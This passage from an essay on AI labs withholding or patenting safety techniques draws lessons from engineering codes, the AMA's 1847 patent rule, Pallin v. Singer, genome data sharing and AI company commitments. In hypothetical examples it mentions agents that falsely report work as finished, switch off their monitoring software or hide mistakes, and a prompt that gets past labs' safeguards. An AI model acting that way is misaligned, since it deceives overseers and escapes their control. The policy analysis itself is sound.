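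Wasil and colleagues recommend that each lab set up a board to review risky publications, but the board would consider corporate interests as well as catastrophic risks. Its members would normally be employees, who might fear retaliation if they disagreed with the lab's leaders. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove security-sensitive and commercially sensitive information from outside evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This rule would stop a lab from hiding embarrassing results, but if it were applied to safety know-how in general, a lab could still withhold a technique because it was commercially valuable.

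Under a stricter norm, the lab would ask whether it would still withhold the finding if no competitor could profit from it. If not, it is withholding the finding to protect its business rather than for some other reason, such as fear of misuse. The lab should answer separately for each part of the finding and each group that might receive it.

A lab that finds a prompt that gets past several companies' safeguards has good reason to keep the exact wording from the public, even if no competitor could profit from it, because attackers could use it immediately. But the other companies need the wording to test their own models, so fear of misuse doesn't convincingly explain a refusal to share it with them in confidence. The lab should tell the affected companies and a government institute, then announce the general problem once they have had time to respond.

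Suppose a lab learns how to train AI agents not to report work as finished when it isn't. The method would help competitors sell more reliable agents, but would tell an attacker very little. The lab's reason for keeping it secret would be almost entirely commercial, so under a sharing norm the lab should be expected to publish it. The lab could still protect its customers' records and any unrelated training methods.

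Fear of misuse is an even weaker excuse for enforcing a patent on a safety technique. Attackers can already read how the technique works in the patent, and a lawsuit would mainly stop law-abiding competitors from using it.

Asking whether a lab would still withhold a technique if no competitor could profit from it works less well when the technique raises capability, because competitors are then part of the danger. A lab may sincerely fear that a careless rival would use the technique to build a more powerful model sooner. That fear would also disappear if no competitor could profit, so the lab would fail the test even though its motive was not commercial. It then helps to look at whether the lab uses the technique in its own products. If it doesn't, it is giving something up for caution. A lab that sells the improved model while keeping the technique from its rivals is profiting from its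 caution, and should have to show that the technique improves general abilities much more than safety.

A lab can be right to withhold a finding even if its motive is to keep an advantage over competitors. Publishing a working attack, for example, would be dangerous however much the lab gained from secrecy. Labs should therefore decide what to release, and to whom, by comparing how much it would help attackers and defenders. Whether secrecy also gives the lab a competitive advantage helps others judge whether to believe its explanation.

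Outsiders can't know a lab's motives for withholding a finding, and its leaders may deceive themselves about them. Someone with no stake in the lab's sales should therefore examine the finding, and a government institute could do this for findings it already receives. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a formal procedure for judging whether information is too hazardous to publish. Outside checks of any kind seem rare. In a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, assessed by one person, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim.

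The norm could also make secrecy less rewarding. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should not count a safety claim as strong scientific evidence if researchers cannot share the evidence for it even in confidence. They could still mention the claim. Under this rule, a lab could keep a dangerous result secret, but could not also use it to persuade other scientists that its model was safe.

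## What do codes of ethics and company commitments require?

A norm against withholding would be easier to enforce if a profession or the labs had already written it down. The main codes for engineers and computing professionals require members to put the public first and report dangers, but none forbids patenting a safety technique or keeping it secret. The labs' commitments are mostly about disclosing risks. American doctors once had a rule against both patents and secrecy, and its history shows how much such a rule can do before the law intervenes.

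### What the computing and engineering codes require

The three codes most relevant to people who build AI systems come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), IEEE and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). ACM and IEEE are international societies for computing and engineering, and NSPE is an American society whose members include licensed engineers. In its current code, ACM (2018) calls the public good "the paramount consideration". IEEE and NSPE tell their members to hold paramount "the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

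| Subject | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting danger | Report signs of risk; if leaders do not act, it may be necessary to blow the whistle | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any appropriate authority |
| Sharing knowledge | Share technical knowledge with the public, as the context allows | Improve public understanding of technology, including intelligent systems | Engineers "are encouraged" to extend public knowledge of engineering |
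| Employers' secrets | Keep them, unless they are evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code | No specific rule | Keep them, unless the employer consents or the law or the code requires otherwise |
| Patents | Respect them, but do not "unduly oppose reasonable uses" of one's own work | No specific rule | Recognise the proprietary interests of others |

A duty to report a danger doesn't require anyone to share the remedy. Suppose an engineer finds that her lab's agents sometimes switch off the software that monitors them, and then works out how to train them not to. Until the fix is in place, all three codes give her reason to report the problem. Once it is, her lab's product is no longer dangerous in this way, although rivals' agents may have the same fault. IEEE's wording is the broadest because it doesn't limit the danger to an employer's own products. She could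 reasonably read it as a duty to warn people about the rivals' agents, but the other labs would still have to find their own fix.

The duties to share knowledge are weaker and have a different purpose. ACM's principle is that the public should understand what computers can do, where they fail and how people can attack them. A clear public lecture on the weaknesses of AI agents would satisfy this principle, even if the speaker left out everything a competitor would need to fix those weaknesses.

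Public safety overrides an employer's confidentiality only in limited cases. ACM lets members disclose a secret only if it is evidence of wrongdoing, and only to "appropriate authorities". NSPE allows disclosures that its code requires, such as warning an authority when somebody has overruled an engineer and lives are at risk. A separate NSPE clause, with no stated exception for safety, forbids engineers to reveal an employer's "technical processes" without consent, and a method of training agents is a technical process. IEEE has no confidentiality clause, but it requires members to avoid unlawful conduct, which includes stealing trade secrets. None of the three codes authorises an engineer to give a technique to another company.

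"Paramount" could be read literally, so that public safety outweighs everything else and withholding a method that would save lives breaks the code, whatever the detailed clauses allow. The ACM code leaves some room for this reading. ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical judgment, not an algorithm, and allows members to break a rule for a "compelling" ethical reason if they accept responsibility for doing so. A conscientious researcher could use this argument to press her managers to publish. It would be a weak basis for disciplining anyone, since another member could read the same code and conclude that she should respect the trade secret.

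ACM's code comes closest to addressing patents on safety techniques. An earlier version required members to honour patents and treated violations as contrary to professional behaviour. The current version also requires respect for patents and trade secrets, and says that people who put effort into an invention should expect to gain from it. But it also says that the public good sometimes requires exceptions to a creator's control. If Google sued a small non-profit for using its patented red-teaming method to test a model, that might go against the code's guidance not to unduly oppose reasonable uses of one's work. Charging a rival lab a moderate fee probably would not. Both answers are guesses, because ACM doesn't define "unduly" or "reasonable".

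ACM also doesn't assume that openness is always right. In a fictional case study published with its code of ethics, a medical researcher called Quinn has built a tool that links three anonymised datasets, and suggests releasing the source code so that others can check it for bugs. ACM warns that the tool could help someone identify the people in the data. It suggests that Quinn consult the ethics board and consider giving the source code only to people who ask for it and accept restrictions. An AI researcher with a dual-use finding could follow the same advice.

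All three codes apply to individuals. NSPE notes that its code applies to "real persons", though it adds that real persons also set company policies. An executive who belongs to the society therefore can't escape the code by saying the company made the decision. But the people who decide whether a lab patents a technique may be lawyers and managers who belong to none of these societies.

### The rule American doctors adopted in 1847

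Doctors went much further. In May 1847, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a *Code of Medical Ethics* that called it "derogatory to professional character" for a physician to hold a patent on a surgical instrument or a medicine. The same clause condemned the use of a "secret nostrum", a remedy whose contents the seller would not reveal. The AMA reasoned that if the remedy worked, "any concealment regarding it is inconsistent with beneficence and professional liberality", and that if it was valuable only because it was mysterious, the physician was either ignorant or greedy. The code also barred physicians from endorsing other people's patented or secret medicines.

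This is a full norm against withholding, because it covers secrecy as well as patents. The rule helped patients, but it probably also survived because it served the profession's own interests. The clause comes straight after a ban on advertising and boasting of cures, which the American Medical Association called the ordinary practices of "empirics", its word for quacks. Trained physicians had to compete with sellers of miracle cures, and refusing patents was one way to look different from them.

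The American Medical Association's 1847 rule against patents weakened over time. The AMA revised its code in 1903, 1912 and 1947, and then replaced the code's 48 sections with ten broad principles, according to an introduction to its *Principles of Medical Ethics* (1957). By the 1990s, it accepted patents on medical products and asked Congress to ban only patents on medical methods, according to Rengarajan's *In the Eye of the Patentholder* (1999). The AMA had therefore dropped its objection to patents on medicines and instruments, and was opposing patents on surgical methods, which the 1847 clause had not mentioned.

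### Pallin v. Singer

The dispute that led to the AMA's campaign began in April 1990, when Samuel Pallin, an eye surgeon in Arizona, removed a cataract through a small incision that sealed itself without stitches. A leading eye journal called it old news, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), and a medical newspaper had reported in March that an Arkansas surgeon had done a no-stitch operation in January. Pallin argued that his incision was better and applied for a patent. He received US patent 5,080,111, on a method of cutting the eye so that the wound would be "substantially self-sealing", according to Oblon's *Remedies Under Patents on Medical and Surgical Procedures*.

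Pallin then asked other eye surgeons for royalties. *Legal but Unacceptable* describes how one of them, Jack Singer of New Hampshire, refused to pay and began organising opposition to patents on medical procedures. Pallin sued him in 1993. Rengarajan found that Pallin chose Singer because Singer's incision was the most similar to his own and a victory would have made it easier to enforce the patent against everyone else. According to BioWorld, Pallin accused Singer of infringing the patent by using the incision, teaching it and writing about it. Surgeons improve their methods by discussing them in public, so a successful suit could have discouraged that discussion as well as the operations.

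In June 1994 the AMA's House of Delegates voted to "vigorously condemn the patenting of medical and surgical procedures" (quoted in *The Physician's Immunity Statute*) and to work with Congress to outlaw it. In *The Case Against Medical Procedure Patents*, Yang reports that at least four medical specialty groups also took stands against the practice, and that one declared it unethical.

The lawsuit ended on 28 March 1996 with a consent order, which both sides accepted. It declared parts of the patent invalid and barred Pallin from enforcing any of it, according to FindLaw's *Patents on Medical Procedures and The Physician Profiteer*. The patent was vulnerable because other surgeons had used stitchless incisions before him. Rengarajan concludes that this prior art, taken together, made Pallin's version obvious to an ordinary eye surgeon.

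By then two members of Congress, one of them a plastic surgeon, had proposed a ban on patents for medical and surgical procedures. Biotechnology companies opposed any restriction on what inventors could patent. Congress passed a narrower law in autumn 1996. Inventors can still patent a medical procedure, but they generally can't obtain damages or a court order against a medical practitioner who performs it. In the Congressional Record (1996) for 30 September, a senator who was also a surgeon argued that doctors would have invented such procedures anyway, so royalties would be a windfall, and that patents threatened doctors' tradition and "ethical duty" of exchanging information freely.

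The law does not apply to patents with an effective filing date before 30 September 1996, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *A medical treatment defence*, so it would not have protected Singer from Pallin's patent. It covers practitioners and related health care organisations when they carry out a "medical activity". American Medical News (2008) reported that others, including universities and medical education companies, might still be at risk. The Commission found no similar defence in the patent laws of comparable developed countries.

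### What the norm achieved before the statute

For a long time doctors did not use patents to keep procedures from one another. Hu and Mallin write that physicians who patented a method mainly wanted credit for it and did not expect to make money, and that they rarely enforced such patents until Pallin's case. The norm did less to discourage doctors from applying for patents. Procedure patents had been rare, but Yang reports one attorney's estimate that by the mid-1990s the patent office was granting as many as fifteen a week.

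Professional disapproval may not fully explain the lack of lawsuits, because these patents were also hard to enforce. FindLaw notes that Pallin could have claimed royalties from thousands of surgeons, but only if he could identify them and collect. The surgeon in the Senate warned that patent owners would have to demand surgical notes and other medical records to find out who had used a method. A doctor with no moral objection to suing colleagues might still have decided it was not worth the trouble. AI labs with patents on internal safety tests may reach the same conclusion.

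The norm had a clearer effect after Pallin broke it. Singer could refuse to pay and expect his profession to support him. The medical societies already agreed that doctors should share their methods, so they could condemn Pallin quickly and ask Congress for a specific remedy. Surgeons' habit of sharing had also left a record of earlier operations, which helped defeat the patent in court. But condemnation alone did not stop Pallin, who kept litigating until 1996 even though the AMA had voted against procedure patents in 1994.

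Rengarajan doubts that a statute was needed. He argues that changes at the patent office could have met doctors' concerns, and that patents on medical methods are unlikely to be a significant problem. Even so, the law spares a surgeon from spending years proving that a colleague's patent should never have been granted.

AI labs could copy the doctors' rule, but they would find it harder to keep. Few doctors owned a procedure patent, and any of them might have had to pay for someone else's, so most of them lost nothing by condemning such patents. A lab with a large patent portfolio would give something up. Its patents are most like those on drugs and devices, which companies develop at great expense and sell in competition with one another. The AMA stopped objecting to product patents, and the 1996 law did not affect them.

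### Codes without licences

It's hard to tell whether a written code changes what people do. In *AMA Code of Ethics still applies a century later*, Arthur Derse, a doctor who teaches medical ethics, explains that the AMA's code has no legal force but has "ethical persuasive force", and that courts have cited it in their decisions. He adds that 86% of his students agree that the code helps them understand medical ethics. This is evidence that the code is useful in teaching, but it doesn't show whether students later follow it at work.

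Defenders of codes can reply that a code can be useful without persuading each reader, because it can also work through institutions. An American state can require engineers to hold a licence for certain work, and a licensing board with its own rules of conduct can discipline engineers who break them, even those who have never read them, including by taking away their right to practise.

AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, so this reply does not help much in their case. ACM can act only against its members. It treats breaches of its code as inconsistent with membership, and its Committee on Professional Ethics decides complaints. A researcher whom ACM expelled could still work at a lab. Colleagues might not hear about the expulsion, since ACM's policies have tended to release information about complaints only to those who need to know, according to Communications of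 the ACM. A draft revision proposed telling more people about the more serious cases. That would matter for a sharing norm, because a society that can't stop people from working can do little to them except damage their reputation.

A licence would not necessarily help to spread safety techniques either, because licensing boards also protect employers' information. The head of Ohio's engineering board told NSPE that engineers sometimes take information with them when they change jobs, and some have used it at their new firm. He advised asking the old employer first. NSPE also reports that a committee of the national council that writes model rules for licensing boards has recommended forbidding engineers to profit personally from confidential information without consent. The proposed rule would cover technical processes and specialised knowledge that belong to a particular situation, but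 not general engineering knowledge.

If AI developers needed a licence with rules like these, a researcher who reported a dangerous model could point to a professional duty to do so. But a researcher who took an unpublished safety method to another lab could be sued and also lose her licence. Licensing would encourage sharing only if its rules included a duty to share, or at least an exception to confidentiality for techniques that prevent serious harm.

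Employers could do more without waiting for a licensing system. ACM tells leaders to adopt policies that reflect its code, publicize them and reward people who comply. A lab that followed this advice could count published safety findings towards promotion and require managers to give a written reason for blocking publication. But this would be voluntary, and a code is least likely to influence the labs most inclined to withhold their findings.

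### What AI companies have promised

AI developers have also made commitments, some of them to governments. These mostly concern risks, such as what a model can do and how it might fail. Few deal with methods for making models safer, and none limits how a company may enforce its patents. OpenAI addressed patent enforcement in a separate pledge.

| Commitment | Sharing safety methods | Disclosing risks | Who checks? |
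|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar research-culture principle (2017) | A general call for cooperation | A general call for transparency | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | OpenAI expects sharing safety research to become more important | No specific duty | OpenAI |
| White House commitments (2023) | Join a forum that develops shared standards and good practice | Share information about risks with other companies and governments, and report publicly on models | Companies report on themselves |
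| Seoul commitments (2024) | No specific duty | Publish a framework for managing severe risks, and give trusted bodies more detail | Mostly companies themselves |
| White House accord (2026) | Published accounts mention none | Safety controls and audits | Auditors, with no penalties |

One of the 23 Asilomar AI principles calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, observes that the principle doesn't distinguish between cooperating on safety and cooperating on AI development in general. Everyone she interviewed agreed with it, perhaps because it requires so little. Susan Craw, a computing professor, thought it might work better in universities than in companies, which have to worry about competitive advantage. John Havens, who ran an IEEE initiative on AI ethics,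 wanted a next step that would tell people what to do.

Shahar Avin, a researcher on catastrophic risks, was more hopeful. He told Conn that companies' commitment to open publication seemed to be growing into a norm and was putting pressure on less open companies. Skilled AI researchers were in such demand that they could insist on openness as well as on their salaries. A professional norm can work this way without a licence, but only as long as researchers care about openness and labs need them. Eight years later, scientists at Google DeepMind complained that the company had made it harder to publish.

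OpenAI's Charter comes closest to a promise to share methods. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published in general, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. This is the right distinction, but OpenAI did not say how much safety research it would share, or how soon, so it would be hard to prove that it had broken its word even if it published only one safety paper a year.

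In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to share information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards and good practice. That month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meta and Amazon later joined.

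OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, lists what the company did next: system cards for six products, agreements to let the American and British AI safety institutes test its models, the forum's publications on good practice, and a $10 million fund for AI safety. The forum's publications are the clearest example of shared methods, since system cards rarely give enough detail to reproduce a safeguard.

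In the same update, OpenAI describes access controls and other measures that protect its "high value algorithmic secrets". Guarding a powerful model against theft is part of responsible development, and the White House commitments included protecting model weights. But a new way of training a model to behave safely is also an algorithm, and might be valuable to competitors. OpenAI doesn't say in the update whether it would keep such a method secret or share it as safety research. A lab could withhold the method and describe the decision as good security.

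At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. They promised to be open about how they carried these out, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they were still supposed to give more detail to trusted bodies such as their home governments. Under the commercial exception, the company itself first judges whether the harm to its business outweighs the public benefit, and outsiders rarely see enough to challenge that judgment.

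Anthropic keeps a public record of how it meets such commitments on its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. Under the heading of sharing information on risks, it lists its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, testing by government institutes and work with academic researchers. It also publishes reports on the risks of its systems every three to six months, and independent outsiders can review them. Anthropic writes that it uses two of its blogs to share "some" findings from its research on emerging risks, such as AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Sharing only some findings is consistent with every commitment in the table, because none of them specifies how much a company must share.

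Anthropic also reports that the forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with a broader range of organisations outside its membership. This could help small developers and independent researchers, but how much will depend on whether they receive only warnings about threats or also members' methods for countering them.

The latest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Audits would be better than self-assessment if the auditors were independent and had access to the information they needed. The accord is voluntary, unlike the rules behind the EU's Code of Practice.

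An audit can also succeed without spreading any know-how. An auditor might confirm that a lab's monitoring works well, while the lab keeps the design to itself and its competitors struggle with the same problem. An auditor that worked for several labs might know that one had the solution another needed, but its duty of confidentiality would normally stop it from passing the solution on. Signatories could ask auditors to list the completed safety studies that each lab had not shared, with the lab's reason for withholding each one. The auditors could publish the number of studies and the types of reason without revealing the findings. This would give outsiders a first rough measure of how much safety know-how labs withhold.

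## Does the norm of open science survive commercial pressure?

Scientists shared their findings long before AI companies promised to, mostly without a written code. The sociologist Robert Merton described their norm that findings belong to the community, and called it "communism". Many AI researchers trained at universities that worked this way, so the norm might discourage them from withholding findings at a company even where no law or contract does. Genetics is the best field for checking whether the norm survives commercial pressure, because it became commercially valuable in the 1990s and researchers measured how much their colleagues shared.

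### What scientists get in return

Scientists who follow Merton's norm give up control of a finding and receive credit for it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, describes how this works at AI conferences, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. Authors can't stop anyone from using the ideas in a published paper, and can only demand a citation. But the paper gives them status and helps their careers. Employers often prefer applicants who have published at leading conferences, and universities and some company labs consider publications in promotions.

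Scientists also used to lose almost nothing by publishing basic discoveries, and they gained credit for it. According to a 2005 report from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, quoted in Open Access News' *How patents impede research* (2005), such discoveries once had little immediate commercial value for the scientists who made them, though other researchers could find them very useful.

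Both conditions can fail inside a company. Suppose a researcher at a lab finds a cheap way to stop AI agents from hiding their mistakes. At a university, a paper about it might help her get a permanent job. At a lab that promotes people for improving its products, she would spend weeks writing the paper and it would not help her get promoted. If she owns shares in the lab, helping its competitors could cost her money. She might still want to publish, out of conviction or to impress a future employer. The company has less reason to publish than she does, because the credit goes mainly to her and she can take it with her when she leaves.

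### How funders enforced the Bermuda Principles

Even in universities, the norm did not always cover the data behind a finding. The geneticist David Haussler says in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that before the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, "a successful investigator held onto their own data as long as they could".

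In February 1996 the project's scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed on rules for sharing the data. Under these Bermuda Principles, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, large sequencing centres would release assembled stretches of more than 1,000 DNA letters as soon as possible, in some centres automatically every day. They would send finished sequences to public databases at once, and all the data would be in the public domain. An American policy from 1992 had allowed six months before release. The new rule was partly meant to stop the centres from gaining a privileged position in the use and control of the data.

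According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the idea came from biologists who studied a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. In the 1970s and 1980s they began sharing unpublished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, later became leaders in human genome sequencing and argued for doing the same there.

A small community's habit probably would not have spread across six countries without funders' support. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, so other countries had to accept daily release to stay in the project. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to existing or planned policies on publicly funded research. The economist Williams (2012) notes in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* that scientists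 expected breaking the rules to count against a centre when it next applied for a grant.

The rules also rewarded centres for releasing data. At a second meeting in 1997, participants agreed that a centre could reserve part of the genome for up to a year, so that others would not duplicate its work. But it could reserve only about three times as much as it had released in the previous year, so a centre that withheld its data would soon have had little left to work on.

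Daily release let other teams download the data and take the credit by publishing an analysis first, so the project revised its rules several times between 1998 and 2003. By 2003, anyone could use the data for nearly any purpose before the centre had published, but the centre kept the right to publish the first analysis of a complete genome, according to Genome Biology (2003). Scientists still gave up control of their data in return for credit, but they did so much earlier.

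The Bermuda Principles applied only to centres funded by the Human Genome Project. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years using private funds, so grant reviewers could not punish it for withholding its data. They can't punish AI labs for withholding either, because the labs don't depend on research grants.

### What Celera's restrictions did to later research

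Celera published a draft of the human genome in 2001. Anyone could view the data on its website, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research. But users could not redistribute it, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

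Williams used this episode to measure how a temporary restriction affects later research. Of the 27,882 genes in her data, 1,682 were at first available only from Celera. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

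This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore followed individual genes over time, and found that scientists published more about a gene once it left Celera's control. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists had shown about the same interest in both groups before 2001. After 2003 they published about equally on both, but they still knew less about how the genes released in 2003 affected health and other traits. The results were consistent with each extra year of restriction permanently setting research back by a year.

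Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Her estimate covers only what happened to genes after Celera had sequenced them, and she does not conclude that genetics would have been better off without the company. The public project sped up after Celera appeared, and many observers credited competition.

Celera's terms were milder than secrecy. Anyone could see the data, academics could use it free for non-commercial purposes, and Celera lost control of it within two years, yet the restrictions had a lasting effect. If safety research is similar, a lab that publishes a method a year late may delay all the work that builds on it.

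### Gene patents had less effect than Celera's contracts

Celera restricted its data by contract. It had also applied for gene patents, but the patent office refused most of them. Gene patents seem to have done much less harm than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications with later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They allowed for this in two ways, and both suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

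Williams worked on both studies, so the contrast isn't a disagreement between economists. One likely explanation is that contracts and patents restrict people at different times. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they could see the data, and companies expected to negotiate before selling anything. But a scientist could read a patented sequence without permission and keep working unless the owner objected.

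Surveys of scientists support this explanation. In late 2004 the sociologist John Walsh and two colleagues surveyed 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and non-profits. The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* reports that only 5% regularly checked for patents on work related to their research. Only 8% believed they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years.

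The researchers had much more trouble getting materials such as cell cultures and genetically modified animals from one another. Walsh and his colleagues also surveyed 93 scientists working on three proteins of great commercial interest, where patents should have caused the most difficulty.

| Group | Trouble with patents | Trouble getting materials |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | Nobody abandoned a project in two years, and about 1% delayed an experiment by more than a month | In one year, about 1 in 14 abandoned a project and 1 in 6 had one delayed by more than a month |
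| Scientists studying the three proteins | 3% stopped a project in two years | 30% did not receive the last material they had asked for |

### Why scientists refused to share

Refusals were common even after a scientist had published. In 2002 Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher in Boston, and his colleagues reported a survey of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most federal medical research funding. Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) reports that 47% of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials related to published findings had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Secrecy News' *Secrecy in Genetics* (2002) also reports that 28% of geneticists had been unable to confirm published research because of such refusals. MIT Technology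 Review reports that 73% thought withholding was slowing progress in their field.

The 47% figure counts every geneticist who had at least one request refused, even if nineteen others were granted. Only about 10% of all requests were refused. The share of geneticists who said they had refused a request was also much lower than 47%, at 12%, perhaps because a few well-known scientists received most of the requests, or because people remember other people's refusals better than their own.

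Walsh and his colleagues found a higher refusal rate of 18% for requests that genomics researchers made in 2003 and 2004. Scientists may have become less willing to share, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because Walsh's team asked only about materials, which take more effort to supply than information.

When Walsh's team asked scientists why they had refused to supply materials, most blamed the cost and effort or wanted to protect their own chance to publish. Few mentioned money. But scientists with commercial activities, such as a start-up company or licensing income, refused more often than others, even after the team allowed for how many requests they received and how much competition they faced. The team trusted this result more than the scientists' own explanations, since people prefer to give respectable reasons. Patents on a material made no significant difference to whether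 scientists supplied it. Walsh told The Scientist that the problem was "not patents per se" but a combination of competition, the wish to publish first, and commercial interests.

Scientists want to publish first because Merton's exchange gives credit only to whoever is first. A scientist therefore has reason to hide her data until her paper is ready, and perhaps afterwards if the data could lead to another paper. Credit encourages scientists to publish results but can discourage them from sharing what others need to build on those results. A safety researcher at a lab might likewise publish a result but keep the test data for her next paper, even if her employer would let her release it.

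HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* covers a survey in which 44% of geneticists admitted withholding data. Those who did were more likely than the others to have business ties, such as consulting work or shares in a company. The ties may not have caused the secrecy, because a scientist with a valuable finding attracts both companies and requests for data. But the link is a bad sign for AI labs, where employees commonly own shares. Scientists who withheld data were also more likely to have been discouraged from sharing during their training. If scientists learn secrecy from the people who train them, a researcher whose first job is at a secretive lab may never develop the habit of sharing.

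### Would a norm against patents be enough?

Refusals to share obstructed academic biologists more than patents did, so a norm aimed only at patents would have missed most of their problem. But patents can also be a serious obstacle, as they were in genetic testing. In a 2001 survey cited in *Continental drift?*, a study of genetic testing in Europe, 53% of American laboratories had decided not to develop or perform a genetic test because of a patent. A US government report in 2010 found that patents had generally limited the availability of genetic tests. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could not patent human genes merely by isolating them.

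Testing laboratories probably reported more trouble because many of them charge for tests. A patent owner has little to gain by suing a university biologist, who doesn't take sales from the owner and may discover something useful. The owner has much more reason to sue a laboratory that sells a competing test. AI labs sell competing products and employ lawyers who read patents, so in this respect they resemble testing laboratories more than university biologists.

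Patents may also have seemed harmless to university biologists only because a norm already protected the biologists. In *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, the legal scholar Eisenberg (2008) reviews the surveys and considers whether researchers avoid trouble by ignoring patents that owners don't enforce. If so, the low figures in Walsh's survey are partly due to an informal norm of tolerance, and one determined owner could change them by suing, as Samuel Pallin sued another eye surgeon.

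The comparison with AI has another weakness. Breeding mice or growing cells for a stranger costs money each time, whereas an AI lab can share test code for almost nothing once somebody has prepared it. Cost should therefore explain fewer refusals in AI than in biology, and refusals should be harder to excuse. But AI labs have much stronger commercial reasons to refuse than most university biologists did. The evidence from genetics supports giving secrecy as much attention as patents, but it is a weaker guide to how much harm each would do in AI.

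### Openness in machine learning

In some ways, machine-learning researchers are more open than geneticists were. They often post papers online before peer review, and conferences generally tolerate this. Shevlane reports that colleagues also expect them to release the software they write about, so that others can check and build on it.

They have defended this openness in public. In 2018, after the publisher of *Nature* announced a journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence* that would charge for access, many researchers signed a statement saying they would not submit papers to it, review for it or edit it. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash as evidence of the field's strong norms of openness. The journal launched anyway in 2019.

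The signatories gave up little by joining the boycott, because they could publish elsewhere for free and their employers didn't care which journal they avoided. A researcher who refused to work for a secretive lab would give up a salary and access to the newest models. The signatories also objected to a publisher charging readers for papers, whereas a lab that withholds a finding publishes no paper at all.

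Conferences have more direct power over authors. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that many leading conferences have pushed authors to release code and data. NeurIPS, for example, makes authors complete a checklist on whether they have provided what others need to reproduce their results. Authors may answer no and give a reason, and reviewers should not normally reject a paper just because its code is missing.

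These rules apply only to people who submit papers, because the only penalty a conference can impose is rejection. If a lab completes ten safety studies and submits three, it has to answer the checklist only for those three, and the conference never learns about the others. The lab can also post a study on its own blog and reach most of the people who matter without any reviewer asking for the code. Preprints spread findings quickly, but they also make it easier for a well-known lab to get attention without a conference.

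If a conference made code release compulsory, university researchers who need the publication would comply, but labs that had been willing to describe a method without releasing its code might stop submitting. Other researchers would then no longer have reviewers' checks on those labs' claims. The rule would work best if labs' own researchers still wanted conference papers enough to press their managers to release the code.

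Conference rules don't prevent patents either. Shevlane notes that companies sometimes patent a technique they have published, as DeepMind did with automated red teaming.

Recent evidence suggests that commercial pressure has weakened the norm in companies without destroying it. In 2025 scientists at Google DeepMind complained of new limits on publishing, while Anthropic was still posting safety research regularly in 2026. These companies hire from the same pool of researchers, so a shared professional norm can't explain the difference, and much must depend on what each company's managers want. Other factors besides commercial pressure also influence publication, since the fall in generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues found in 2024 seems to have affected universities too.

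Where the norm of open science survives, it applies as much to techniques that make models more capable as to safety techniques, and a researcher who follows it may resist attempts to hold back dangerous work. Shevlane found that people who tried to restrict the release of risky AI systems met resistance from other researchers and made slow progress. A norm against safety hoarding would have to be narrower, leaving labs free to keep most of their capability research secret. That should make it easier for companies to accept, but researchers would not already have learned it at university.

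## What made sharing norms work or fail in other industries?

Other industries have had to build sharing norms without much help from universities, usually after people had died, and their results vary widely. Useful questions for each case are what the owners shared, what they gave up by sharing it, who could see a breach, and what followed. Cases in which an inventor gives away a single device are simpler than those in which a whole industry has to keep sharing for decades, because the inventor decides only once.

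### Davy's lamp

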